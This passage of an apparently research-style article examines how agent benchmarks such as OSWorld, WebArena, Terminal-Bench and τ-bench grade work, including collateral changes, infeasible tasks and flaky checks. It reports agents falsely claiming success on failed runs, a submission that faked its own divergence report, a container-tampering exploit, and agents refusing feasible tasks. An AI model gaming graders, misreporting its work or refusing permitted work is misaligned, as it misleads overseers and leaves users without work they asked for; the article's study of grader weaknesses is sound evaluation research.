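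The failure is partly due to the benchmark's tool, which accepted a value of the wrong type. In the contract task, a different tool rejected an invalid option when the same agent first tried to file the ticket, and the agent corrected the call. It might also have fixed the email setting if the first tool had returned an error. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent, which is fair in the environment they built, but the agent might succeed in a company whose software checks its inputs.

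The same weakness could affect the reference solution. When Liu and colleagues build a task, they replay its reference calls and reject the task if a tool does not exist, an argument is invalid or the program stops with an error. A reference that passed the text "False" to this tool would raise no error, so the grader would have the wrong goal database and reject agents that stored the correct value. Replaying the calls therefore doesn't show that they do what the request asks. People also reviewed the tasks, reducing 852 candidates to 574 before the final selection.

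### How often collateral changes decide the verdict

A targeted grader is a reasonable choice if agents almost never make collateral changes. An overall pass rate does not show how often they do, because it counts a run with a collateral change the same as a run that misses a required change.

Agent-Diff's two measures give a partial clue to why runs failed, since only runs without unrequested changes earn partial credit. In the tests without documentation, Grok 4.1 Fast passed 52% of tasks but scored 74.9 out of 100. Much of that score probably came from runs that left some work undone but changed nothing else. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 50% and scored 49.3, so its failed runs seem to have earned very little, possibly because they made unrequested changes or accomplished nothing. The comparison is rough because tasks with more assertions count for more in the score.

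Liu and colleagues give more direct evidence from one of their strongest agents, which combined the Kimi K3 model with a program called DeepAgents and failed 101 of the 420 tasks. They examined every failure, compared the agent's calls with the reference calls, and gave each database failure a cause.

| Cause of the database failure | Share of database failures |
|---|---|
| The agent wrote to the wrong record or wrote the wrong value | 60% |
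| The agent never made the required write | 28% |
| The agent made a redundant or duplicate write | 11% |

Only the last cause clearly requires a search for collateral changes. An agent that updates the wrong employee's record also makes a collateral change, but it usually leaves the right record unchanged, so a targeted assertion on the right record would detect the error. In the refund example, the assertion on card A detects a refund to the wrong card for the same reason.

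The 11% of database failures caused by redundant or duplicate writes amounts to about 3 to 11 of the 420 runs. The agent passed the answer check on 82.4% of tasks and both checks on 76.0%, so about 27 runs failed only the database check. The other failed runs may also have failed it, so the total number of database failures is between 27 and 101. For this agent, a grader that missed all the redundant and duplicate writes would raise the database pass rate by less than 3 percentage points.

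That is a small effect on a score, but it could matter a great deal to a company that runs thousands of such tasks a day. The estimate is based on a strong agent limited to fixed tools within one department. A weaker agent, or one that writes its own code, might make more collateral changes.

An agent may also create unrequested records because it lacks the tools to do what the user asked. Bechard and colleagues describe an agent that had to order an iPad Pro. It found the product in the company's catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The run failed because no order existed. If the agent had then found a way to order the iPad, a check on the order alone would have passed the run, even though the support team would still have had to deal with the ticket.

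Checking for unrequested changes matters most in tasks that only ask for information, because these tasks require no database change that a targeted assertion could check. A grader that reads only the answer would pass an agent that correctly reported a contract's expiry date but also changed the date in the database. OfficePrism requires the database to remain unchanged in these tasks. An agent that does nothing also meets that requirement, so the grader must still check the answer.

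## Checking output files and desktop applications

An agent that works on a desktop computer can leave its result in a spreadsheet, a browser setting or a draft email. A desktop grader has to find each result, open it in the right format and decide which differences matter, whereas a database grader reads every record in the same way.

### How OSWorld grades a desktop task

Each task in *OSWorld* runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state the benchmark can save and restore. A configuration file for the task controls five steps:

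1. Prepare the machine by restoring a saved state, copying in the task's files and opening applications.
2. Let the agent work with the mouse and keyboard until it stops or reaches the step limit.
3. Tidy up, for example by saving an open file or bringing a window to the front.
4. Fetch the evidence with a "getter" function, which extracts a file, a setting or the text in a window.
5. Pass the evidence and the expected values to an evaluator function, which returns a score from 0 to 1.

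The tasks use 134 different evaluator functions, and each task's evaluation took about two hours to write and check. For LibreOffice, a free office suite, the function usually opens the final file and either compares it with a reference file or checks one property, such as the page style. For Chrome, it can read the stored cookies. If the agent has to write an email, the grader reads the unsent text in the composing window. Some correct answers change over time, such as a researcher's citation count, so the grader looks up the current value when it runs.

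### What a spreadsheet check compares

In one OSWorld task, a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The spreadsheet opens at 260%. The research organization Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that the evaluator function checks only whether the zoom level has gone down. An agent therefore passes even if it zooms out to an impractical 10% or changes the contents of the cells. A better function would set a minimum zoom level, though its author would have to decide how much counts as "a little".

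Tasks that edit data need a grader that compares cells. *SheetAlign* (2026), a paper about spreadsheet agents, describes one from a project called Spreadsheet-RL that reads only the cells the task specifies. It rounds numbers to two decimal places, treats numbers stored as text as numbers, and converts dates to a common form. For formulas, it compares the calculated results. Every specified cell has to match the reference.

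Suppose a task asks for the total of ten invoices, and the reference has 1,250.00 in B12, the only target cell. The table shows how these rules would grade five invented results.

| What the agent leaves | Verdict | Is the work right? |
|---|---|---|
| A formula in B12 that adds up the invoices | pass | Yes |
| The number 1250, typed into B12 | pass | Only if the total never has to update |
| The text "1250.00" in B12 | pass | Not if another sum includes B12, because Excel's SUM function skips text |
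| The right formula in B12, but an unrelated sheet deleted | pass | No |
| The right formula in B13, with B12 empty | fail | Yes, if the request did not name a cell |

Desktop graders are poorly equipped to find collateral changes such as the deleted sheet. The OSWorld paper says its developers found no efficient way to detect an agent's side effects. Comparing the whole machine with a reference would be impractical because an operating system constantly writes logs and temporary files. A grader could at least compare the rest of the edited file with a reference.

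Some researchers give this search to a model. *DUET* (2026), which develops agents and their graders together, includes a grader prompt for spreadsheet tasks that tells the model to open the workbook, take screenshots where it can, and look for damage to other cells, sheets and formatting. *AIDABench* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, uses an evaluator that can make at most 20 tool calls per file and passes the file if it finds no critical violation in those calls. This rule makes false passes more likely on large files, because the evaluator may never reach the part that contains a fault.

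A spreadsheet file normally stores each formula together with its last calculated result. The Python library openpyxl, which OSWorld uses to read spreadsheets, can write a formula but cannot calculate it. If an agent uses openpyxl to add a correct formula, a grader that reads only stored results finds nothing in the cell. *SheetAlign* avoids this by recalculating every workbook in Microsoft Excel before grading.

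*SkillSpec* (2026), a paper about improving agents' written instructions, deals with the same problem from the agent's side. Its instructions for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, tell the agent to calculate the result in Python and write the number into the cell, even when the user asks for a formula. This prevents a false failure, but the user gets a total that doesn't update when an invoice changes.

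### Correct work that the grader rejects

If an agent edits a document but does not save it, the changes appear on the screen but not in the file on disk, so a grader that reads the disk will fail the run. OSWorld can save the file itself during the third step. That is reasonable for a task about formatting, but it also passes an agent that forgot to save, and a user might discover the missing save only after a crash.

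A grader that saves files automatically could also destroy correct work. Epoch AI estimates that in about 30% of OSWorld tasks, agents can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. An agent working this way may edit the file on disk while LibreOffice still has the old version open. If the grader then saves from LibreOffice, it could overwrite the agent's edits.

Other false failures come from results the task's author did not anticipate. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a post by XLANG Lab, the group that makes OSWorld, describes a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which have an empty line between them. Selecting both paragraphs together also double-spaces the empty line, while formatting them one at a time leaves it unchanged. Both results satisfy the request, so a comparison with one reference document would reject one of them.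 Another task is to join two CSV files, which are tables stored as plain text, but the request does not specify whether to keep the second file's header row.

An evaluator may also require something the user never mentioned. In a car-rental task, the user asks for pickup on the 10th of the month and return on the 11th, but the evaluator also requires both times to be noon. Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. For a task about the median of a list of prices, Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference answer was 24.93.

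Tasks on live websites can break without anyone editing the benchmark. One asks for the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its evaluator finds items by their exact position in the page's code, so if TripAdvisor reorganizes the page, every correct run will be marked as a failure. XLANG Lab reports that speedtest.net removed the CSV export that another task depended on. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release and avoiding websites that keep changing. A frozen copy gives repeatable results, but it doesn't test how an agent handles changes to a familiar site.

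### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

In July 2025, XLANG Lab released a revision called OSWorld-Verified, which addressed more than 300 reported issues. About ten people worked on it for two months. They mainly changed the evaluators and left the tasks alone where they could, so that scores would stay comparable.

To handle websites that had changed, the team replaced some checks on page structure with checks on the page's address. They swapped some heavily protected sites for similar ones and extended booking periods from four months to more than eight. Where a task had several good results, they stored several references and gave full marks for matching any of them. They also loosened comparisons, so spreadsheet checks now ignore a missing "$" in a currency column and image checks allow small differences in colour. The function that compares Word documents can return a score between 0 and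 1 instead of only pass or fail.

Each of these repairs could let some wrong work pass. A page's URL may show that the agent searched for the right dates, but not that the page loaded any results. A comparison that allows small visual differences between two PDF pages might also miss one wrong digit.

Epoch AI reviewed a version released after this revision and still found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. One reviewer examined all 361 tasks that most evaluations use, and a second checked a random sample. XLANG Lab had changed another 10% of the instructions since July 2025. Scores from different dates are therefore from somewhat different tests, and some of the apparent progress may come from repairs to the tasks.

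XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, according to the *OSWorld* project page. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's graders use many weighted checkpoints per task. The leaderboard shows both the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passed and the average share of checkpoints passed. Adding checkpoints leaves less of the work unchecked but creates more chances to reject correct work. If a task had 20 checkpoints and each wrongly rejected 1% of correct work, independently of the others, about 18% of perfect runs would fail at least one.

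### Running tests on the container an agent leaves

Terminal-Bench agents work through a command line inside a container. Zhang and colleagues explain that the grader then runs the task's tests on the container the agent leaves behind. These tests can check that a file exists, read its contents, or run a program the agent wrote. The exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by tampering with the container also scored 100% on Terminal-Bench.

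A test that runs the agent's program can show much more than one that only checks that it exists. In one task from Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark that uses the same method, the agent must write a function that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals. The container starts with a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate.

The official test runs the function on seven hidden recordings of damaged plates and requires every answer to be within 2 cm of the correct position. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI coding agent write a grader for this task. The agent's grader ran the function on recordings of a healthy plate, for which there is no correct position, and the placeholder passed because the grader checked only that the answer was a point on the plate.

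### Totals that match when the records are wrong

Zhang and colleagues audited 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark. Leading agents score below 1% in its hardest tier. Each task has its own evaluator program. A language model reviewed the programs, about 43,000 lines in all, and listed 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one and failed to refute 158.

The researchers then wrote counterexamples for 70 of these faults and ran them through the real evaluators. The evaluators gave the predicted wrong score in 36 cases but not in 2 others, and one counterexample failed to run. The other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solutions for those tasks did not get full marks either. The 36 confirmed faults affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Adding tasks with a surviving but unconfirmed fault raises the number to 62.

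In one of the 27, the agent processes a set of transactions and assigns each to a customer. The evaluator compares five totals with the expected values but never checks which customer a transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks to a result that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Counting the transactions for each customer would catch this error but miss a swap between two customers with ten transactions each, so the evaluator has to compare the customer on every transaction.

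Another task requires a survival analysis, which studies, for example, how long patients live after a treatment. The evaluator searches the agent's script for five text patterns without running it. A single line of code that does nothing can contain all five, and the evaluator accepted a solution with random numbers in place of the survival times. In a genetics task, the agent lists genes whose activity differs between samples, and the evaluator does not penalize wrong genes on the list. Some evaluators are too strict. One gives zero to a script in the standard syntax of SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters.

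Of the 158 surviving faults, 91 made an evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. A counterexample proves that an evaluator can accept wrong work, but not that agents often submit such work. An ordinary agent has little reason to assign every transaction to an unknown customer, but one that learns from the evaluator's scores might start to, because that is easier than matching customers.

### Altered files that are still correct

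A test can be right to accept an altered solution, because the alteration may be harmless. In the experiment described earlier, on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues altered reference solutions by cutting scripts short, changing numbers, deleting records from output files, and changing comparisons in programs, such as "<=" to "<". The tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered solutions. The researchers then checked which of the 44 still did what the task asked.

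| Result of the alteration | Altered solutions |
|---|---|
| The tests rejected it | 89 |
| The tests accepted it, and it was the same in effect as the reference | 15 |
| The tests accepted it, and it differed but met every requirement | 19 |
| The tests accepted it, but it broke a requirement | 10 |
| **Total** | **133** |

In the 15 solutions that were the same in effect, the cut had removed only something like a printed message. Terminal-Bench-Science has an example of a change that could matter in principle but didn't affect the result. In the plate task, the researchers changed "slope <= 0.0" to "slope < 0.0", which matters only when the slope is exactly zero. The altered program still found the damage in all seven recordings.

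Only 10 of the 44 accepted solutions were wrong. If all 89 rejections were right, the tests missed 10 of 99 wrong solutions, or about 10%. Counting all 44 accepted solutions as errors would raise that rate to a third. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the tests accepted 46 of 146 altered solutions, and 5 of those 46 were wrong.

The 10 false passes affect 6 of the 33 tasks, or 18%, compared with 33% of the audited tasks in Agents' Last Exam. This does not show that Terminal-Bench has better graders. The auditing model read each Agents' Last Exam evaluator and designed counterexamples to exploit its particular gaps. The Terminal-Bench solutions were altered in the same few ways whatever the tests checked, so these alterations would expose fewer gaps in equally weak tests. Agents' real mistakes may also be less obvious than a missing record.

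### Numbers that a submission reports about itself

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of its benchmark, ReviveBench. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The researchers recorded the defects while building and checking the benchmark, which has ten tasks where agents repair scientific software that no longer runs and thirteen where agents build engineering or business software from a specification.

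The opposite pattern in Agents' Last Exam probably has much to do with how each team searched for faults. Zhang and colleagues used a model to look for them in the evaluators' code. Liu, Dai and colleagues often found them by asking why a model's work had failed, and in all but one case they first blamed the model. Investigating failures doesn't reveal wrong solutions that pass.

Some of the graders' pass thresholds were impossible to reach. When the researchers solved each case by the method in the specification, the results missed four of the tolerances. In another task, three models produced identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. Agreement between models suggests that a reference is wrong but doesn't prove it. In a geometry task, four submissions agreed on an area but the reference was right,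 because the grader and the program that made the reference used different definitions of area.

One of the two false passes came from a rule that a submission needed to pass only 90% of its cases, so 12 of 13 circuit designs were enough. That threshold would be sensible for noisy measurements, but here the failed case was a proven error in a circuit.

The other false pass came from a task to write a program that simulates flowing fluid. Such programs normally divide the space into a grid and calculate the flow from cell to cell. In an incompressible fluid, as much has to flow into each cell as out of it, and the divergence measures any imbalance. The grader required a divergence close to zero, but it read this number from the submission's own report. One submission had 134 lines and no grid. It copied the exact solutions printed in the specification and always reported a divergence of zero.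 It first failed because one output had the wrong name, but it passed every check after the researchers corrected only that name.

The three strongest models had written real simulations, so their passes may have been deserved. But the researchers withdrew an earlier claim that the task showed models could write such software, since a program could pass without simulating anything. They advise graders to calculate such numbers from the submitted output, as their circuit-layout task does by measuring the wires in the finished layout. In the fluid task, that would stop a program from inventing the divergence, but it might not catch this submission. An exact solution has zero divergence, so flow values copied from the specification should pass. The grader would also need to test flows whose solutions the specification doesn't give.

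## Grading tasks that cannot be done

Some benchmarks deliberately include infeasible tasks, which the agent passes by recognizing that it can't complete them. *OSWorld* takes its infeasible tasks from real users who asked for features that an application had dropped or never had. *WebArena* includes them to test whether agents avoid unfounded claims. One of its tasks asks for the contact number of a shop whose website doesn't give one, so an agent that invents a plausible number fails.

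The final state of the environment is weak evidence on these tasks. Suppose the customer in the refund example asks to cancel a shipped order, which the shop's rules forbid. A correct agent explains this and leaves the database unchanged. The database would look the same if the agent had crashed, never started, or falsely told the customer that the order was cancelled, so an agent that does nothing passes such tasks on τ-bench. Grading them requires positive evidence that the agent recognized the problem.

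### How an agent declares failure

OSWorld gives agents a special action, FAIL, for reporting that they consider a task infeasible. According to *AnyAct* (2026), a paper that tests agents on part of OSWorld, the evaluator for infeasible tasks returns one if the agent's final action is FAIL and zero otherwise, so an agent that crashes or runs out of steps doesn't pass. But an agent could delete the user's files, then output FAIL and get full marks. Comparing the files before and after the run would catch this.

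FAIL also doesn't distinguish an impossible task from one the agent is too weak to do. *OSWorld* reports that some agents, such as Gemini-Pro working only from screenshots, gave up readily and so passed some infeasible tasks.

Zhou and colleagues list three reasons why a task in WebArena may be impossible: the information is missing, the user lacks permission, or the website lacks the function. In all three cases, WebArena accepts "N/A" or equivalent wording as the correct answer, so grading has the usual problems of matching text.

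*WebArena Verified* replaced it with explicit status codes. ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* lists five for failures, and the agent has to return the one that the task's author expects:

- NOT_FOUND_ERROR, for example when the shop has no invoices for the requested months.
- PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR, for example when the user lacks the administrator role needed to delete a project.
- ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED_ERROR, for an operation that the site does not support or has disabled.
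- DATA_VALIDATION_ERROR, for invalid data.
- UNKNOWN_ERROR, for anything else.

It is not always clear which of these codes applies. ServiceNow's example of a disallowed action is a billing page that is "disabled for this role", which could equally describe a missing permission. An agent that investigated properly could choose the missing-permission code and fail. The task's author could prevent this by accepting either code where both are reasonable.

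According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation*, every task also includes a check of the agent's final structured response. A run that crashes before producing a response therefore fails, even if it leaves the website in the right state.

### What an agent scores by always giving up

An agent that outputs FAIL on every OSWorld task would pass the 30 infeasible tasks out of 369 and score 8.1%. That is higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the original *OSWorld* results.

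The share of infeasible tasks varies between versions and subsets of OSWorld. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) counted 27 infeasible tasks among the 361 they ran from OSWorld-Verified for *CURA*, a paper on monitoring computer-use agents. The subset in *AnyAct* has 21 among 198. Ten of those 21 are among the subset's 26 tasks for GIMP, an image editor, and none are among its 47 tasks for making presentations.

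The success rates that Zhou and colleagues published for WebArena imply that 36 of its tasks are unachievable. Rates on these tasks such as 58.33% and 27.78% correspond to 21 and 10 out of 36, and the totals over all 812 tasks fit this count.

| Task set | Infeasible tasks | Score for always declaring failure |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, original | 30 of 369 | 8.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified, as run by Kumar and colleagues | 27 of 361 | 7.5% |
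| OSWorld subset in *AnyAct* | 21 of 198 | 10.6% |
| GIMP tasks in that subset | 10 of 26 | 38.5% |
| WebArena | 36 of 812 | 4.4% |

These scores matter little compared with a modern agent's total, but they can distort the results for a single application such as GIMP, where an agent could score 38.5% without using the program.

Requiring a specific status code lowers the score an agent can get by always giving up, because an agent that always returns the same code passes only the tasks where that code is correct. ServiceNow estimates that guessing among M codes succeeds about once in M tries. The protection depends on how evenly the tasks are spread over the codes. If WebArena Verified kept all 36 unachievable tasks and spread them evenly over five codes, always returning one code would score about 0.9%. If NOT_FOUND_ERROR were the correct code for 30 of the 36, always returning it would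 score 3.7%.

### Giving up on feasible tasks

Early agents very often made the opposite error of declaring a feasible task impossible. In the 2023 WebArena experiments, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to stop if it believed a task was impossible. It gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, or about 426, and correctly gave up on 28 impossible ones.

They also ran GPT-4 without this instruction. The table converts their success rates into numbers of tasks.

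| GPT-4 on WebArena | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks passed, of 776 | 67 (8.6%) | 101 (13.0%) |
| Infeasible tasks passed, of 36 | 28 (77.8%) | 16 (44.4%) |
| All tasks passed, of 812 | 95 (11.7%) | 117 (14.4%) |

Removing one instruction about infeasible tasks from GPT-4's prompt raised its total by 22 tasks. This helped only because WebArena has many more feasible tasks than infeasible ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, GPT-4 would have scored better with the instruction. Two agents' scores are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts give similar instructions about infeasible tasks. WebArena Verified makes prompts more uniform in this respect, since every agent has to know the status codes to fill in its response.

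Recent agents more often have the opposite habit. Kumar and colleagues tested a multi-stage agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus. Before the agent changes anything, a feasibility check reads files, runs harmless commands and searches the web, and it can refuse the task. The check refused 20 of the 27 infeasible tasks and none of the 334 feasible ones. The stage that carries out the task could also declare failure, but it never did in about 9,100 calls, so the agent failed the other seven infeasible tasks.

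The agent made no mistaken refusals, which is encouraging, but this is one agent on one public benchmark. The 74% success rate on infeasible tasks is less certain because there were only 27 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 87%.

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a much larger set of infeasible tasks by removing tools from feasible ones. They started with four existing benchmarks of tool use, including τ-bench, and followed three steps:

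1. Have three strong models attempt each task, and keep the tasks that all of them solve.
2. Find the tools that appear in every successful run.
3. Remove those tools, so that the task should no longer be possible.

Researchers told nine models to judge whether each of 1,036 infeasible tasks was feasible and to answer STOP if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% of the tasks, the lowest rate, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%, the highest.

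Some of these errors may come from requiring the model to answer STOP. The largest Qwen3.5 model sometimes suggested outside services that the user could try instead. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a failure to stop, but a user might find it more helpful than a bare refusal.

Separating planning from execution seems to help. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it wrote the plan and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this exposes missing tools, because the planner has to list the tools it needs before the other model uses them. The pair may also have become more cautious in general. The continuation rate on infeasible tasks can't rule this out, because a model that answered STOP to every task would have a perfect rate of zero.

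### Infeasible tasks that turn out to be possible

A benchmark author can prove that a task is feasible by completing it, but proving it infeasible requires ruling out every route, including ones the author has never thought of. XLANG Lab found several OSWorld tasks where agents discovered such a route. In one, the user wants to change the background of the VS Code editor. The built-in settings don't allow this, so the author marked the task as infeasible, but agents could do it by installing an extension. An agent that did so would score zero because its last action was not FAIL.

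XLANG Lab repaired some tasks by adding restrictions to the instructions, such as using only built-in features. For example, downloading an image is easy, but downloading one within GIMP is impossible. The restriction makes the "impossible" label correct, but few users care which program downloads their image. The agent may also infer from the wording that the obvious method won't work.

In one of XLANG Lab's cases, a user asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is already unavailable. The agent could report success because Bluetooth is off, or failure because there is nothing to switch off. Both answers are defensible, and the final state is the same either way.

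*OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark that reuses many OSWorld tasks, dropped all the infeasible ones because they were ambiguous or had indirect solutions that were hard to grade. One asked the agent to convert a PowerPoint presentation to video and play it in VLC, a media player. An agent might manage this by exporting the slides as images and joining them into a video. Dropping these tasks removes the ones wrongly labeled infeasible, but the benchmark then never tests whether an agent can recognize that a task is impossible and stop.

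Removing tools from a closed set, as Cheng and colleagues did, gives a task's author more control over how the task could be completed. Two people checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. But they considered only whether a remaining tool could replace the missing ones, and a model can sometimes do a task without any tool. If the missing tool converts kilometres to miles, for example, a model can do the arithmetic itself. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 runs by hand, and in 91 of them the model had answered directly, without calling any required tool. They suspect that models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks.

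Epoch AI warns that tasks relying on live websites can also become infeasible. After speedtest.net removed the export function that one task needed, FAIL became the correct answer, but a grader that still checked for the exported file would reject it.

### Scoring feasible and infeasible tasks separately

A single success rate hides the balance between persistence and giving up. The table shows two invented agents on the original OSWorld.

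| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks passed, of 339 | 240 (71%) | 210 (62%) |
| Feasible tasks wrongly declared impossible | 0 | 60 |
| Infeasible tasks correctly declared impossible, of 30 | 0 | 30 (100%) |
| **All tasks passed, of 369** | **240 (65%)** | **240 (65%)** |

Agent A never gives up, even on impossible tasks, which it may claim to have finished. It completes more of the possible tasks than Agent B, which recognizes every impossible task but also refuses 60 that can be done. A company with staff to take over refused tasks might prefer B, while one whose requests are nearly always feasible would probably prefer A.

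Without the second row, B's lower success rate on feasible tasks could be due to ordinary mistakes. The results from Cheng and colleagues leave the same uncertainty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 59.6% of the original tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 51.1%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro also continued on 54.6% of the infeasible tasks, compared with 23.5% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may have refused some feasible tasks out of caution, or it may have made more errors on them.

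*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) grades the steps of a run. One of its scores reflects how hard an agent tries on the feasible parts of a task that it ends up failing, and another reflects how quickly it gives up on infeasible tasks.

A benchmark could also grade feasible and infeasible tasks in pairs. Removing tools to make a task infeasible already produces these pairs, since each altered task has an original that can be done. If an agent had to complete the original and refuse the altered version to earn a point, an agent that always gave up would score zero, as would one that never gave up.

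### Checking the stated reason

An agent can be right that a task is impossible but wrong about why. It might refuse to cancel the shipped order because it looked up the wrong customer and found no such order. OSWorld's evaluator would pass this refusal, since FAIL includes no explanation. Checking status codes would reveal the error if the agent reported "not found" when the correct code was "not allowed". It would not reveal an invented shop policy given as the reason for the right code, because ServiceNow lets agents add a written explanation but doesn't score it.

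The user needs to know why a task cannot be done to decide whether to ask for permission, correct the order number or try another program. A model judge could compare the agent's explanation with one written by the task's author. But a task can be impossible for more than one reason, such as when the order has shipped and the customer has also failed the identity check. The author would have to list every valid reason, or the judge would reject some correct refusals.

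*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of agents' hallucinations, uses a model to judge the agent's reasoning as well as its action. The judge scores a chosen step from 0 to 2, giving 0 for continuing as if the task were possible and 1 for hesitant or exploratory behaviour. The score shows whether the agent noticed the problem, which FAIL alone doesn't. It may be harsh on a careful agent, which often has to open a few more menus before it can say that a feature is missing.

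### Credit for giving up

On a feasible task, OSWorld gives zero both to an agent that admits defeat and to one that does the task wrongly and claims success. Kumar and colleagues found that 64 of their agent's 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported it as done. Declaring it infeasible would have earned full marks if the task really was infeasible, and otherwise zero, the same score as the false report.

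The rules can even make giving up the best strategy for a weak agent. Let q be the share of infeasible tasks and s the agent's success rate on feasible ones. If the agent cannot tell the two apart, always giving up scores q and always trying scores (1 − q) × s. Giving up is better when

s < q / (1 − q).

On the original OSWorld, an agent that completes less than 30/339, or 8.8%, of feasible tasks would score higher by declaring every task infeasible than by always trying. Many of the 2024 agents were below that level. An agent that completes 80% of feasible tasks has the opposite incentive, since it scores 73.5% by always trying.

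An honest admission of failure is worth rewarding because the user then knows that the work remains to be done, and the agent stops spending money on it. Cheng and colleagues found that models used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and users pay for) when they kept working on an infeasible task as when they stopped early.

Deducting points for wrong work seems better than awarding them for admitting defeat on a feasible task. If a benchmark gave 0.2 points for such an admission and nothing for wrong work, an agent would gain by giving up whenever its chance of success was below 20%. Deducting 0.25 points for wrong work and giving nothing for the admission sets the same 20% threshold. But the award would raise the score for always giving up on OSWorld from 8.1% to 26.5%, while the deduction would leave it at 8.1%. Applied to the 64 false claims of success,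 the deduction would lower that agent's score from 80.3%, its share of fully solved tasks, to 75.9%.

No single penalty suits every task, because refunding the wrong customer does more harm than choosing the wrong font. A penalty also makes the grader's mistakes affect scores more. If the grader rejects correct work, the agent would lose 1.25 points instead of 1. A benchmark can avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the numbers of correct results, admitted failures and false claims of success, so readers can apply their own weights.

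## Checks that give different verdicts on the same work

When an agent passes a task on one attempt and fails it on the next, either the agent did something different or the grader returned a different verdict on the same work. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) uses the software engineering definition of a flaky test, which is a test that both passes and fails on the same code. More generally, a flaky check both passes and fails the same final state, whatever form that state takes.

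Some researchers also use "flaky" to describe variation in an agent's results. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test cases and calls 16 of them flaky because the agent passed in some runs and not in others. These repeated runs don't show whether the grader would give the same verdict on the same work.

### Telling the two apart

To test the grader alone, a researcher can grade one piece of saved work several times:

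1. Save what the agent left, such as its patch, a copy of the database or a snapshot of the virtual machine.
2. Make a fresh copy for each grading, because tests can write files or change records.
3. Run the grader on each copy and compare the verdicts.

*SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a coding benchmark that uses images, ran its grader five times on each of 20 saved states from ten tasks. Each state got the same verdict all five times.

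Grading several runs several times shows how much each source contributes. For one task, let pᵢ be the probability that the grader passes the final state of run i. The variance of a single verdict is then

Var(verdict) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where the first term comes from the agent and the second from the grader. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and the grader checks each result five times. Six results always pass, three always fail, and one passes three times out of five. The overall pass rate is 66%, so the total variance is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. The grader's term is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024, or about 11% of the total. Running the agent ten times and grading each result once would give only the total.

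In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran both the agent and the grader on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. When they reran the benchmark's grader on saved outputs, some that had originally passed scored zero.

### Why a check changes its verdict

The table lists common causes, with invented tests of the shop's refund software.

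| Cause | How the test could change its verdict |
|---|---|
| Timing | It waits two seconds for a refund that usually takes one second but sometimes three. |
| Test order | It passes only if another test has already created order 1001. |
| Network access | It fetches an exchange rate from a website that is sometimes down. |
| Dates | It pays with a gift card that expires on 31 December. |
| Random seeds | It picks random prices, and a few of them expose a rounding mistake in the test. |
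| Floating-point differences | It expects exactly 0.6, but adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order gives 0.6000000000000001. |
| Dependency versions | A new version of a library changes an error message that the test checks. |
| Machine load | It exceeds its time limit when other programs are using the processor. |

Rerunning the grader immediately can expose problems with timing, random seeds or machine load, but not failures caused by an expiry date or a new library version, because the date and the library version will be the same a few minutes later.

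*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes two tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, that involve Python sets. Python can list a set's items in a different order each time the program starts. The human-written fixes sort the items and pass every time. Some models' patches leave them unsorted and pass only when the items come out in the order the tests expect.

In this case the patch itself behaves differently from run to run. If users need a fixed order, the patch is wrong and sometimes passes by luck. Otherwise, the patch is right and the test is too strict. Repeated grading reveals the variation, but someone has to read the task to decide whether the patch or the test is at fault.

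### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a correct solution has to pass m tests, and each one fails spuriously with probability q, independently of the others. All of them pass with probability (1 − q)^m, so the grader rejects the correct solution with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If each of 50 tests fails spuriously in 0.1% of runs, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so in a given run is about 4.9%. That chance rises to 18% with 200 tests and 63% with 1,000. To keep it below 1% with 50 tests, each test can fail spuriously no more than about once in 5,000 runs.

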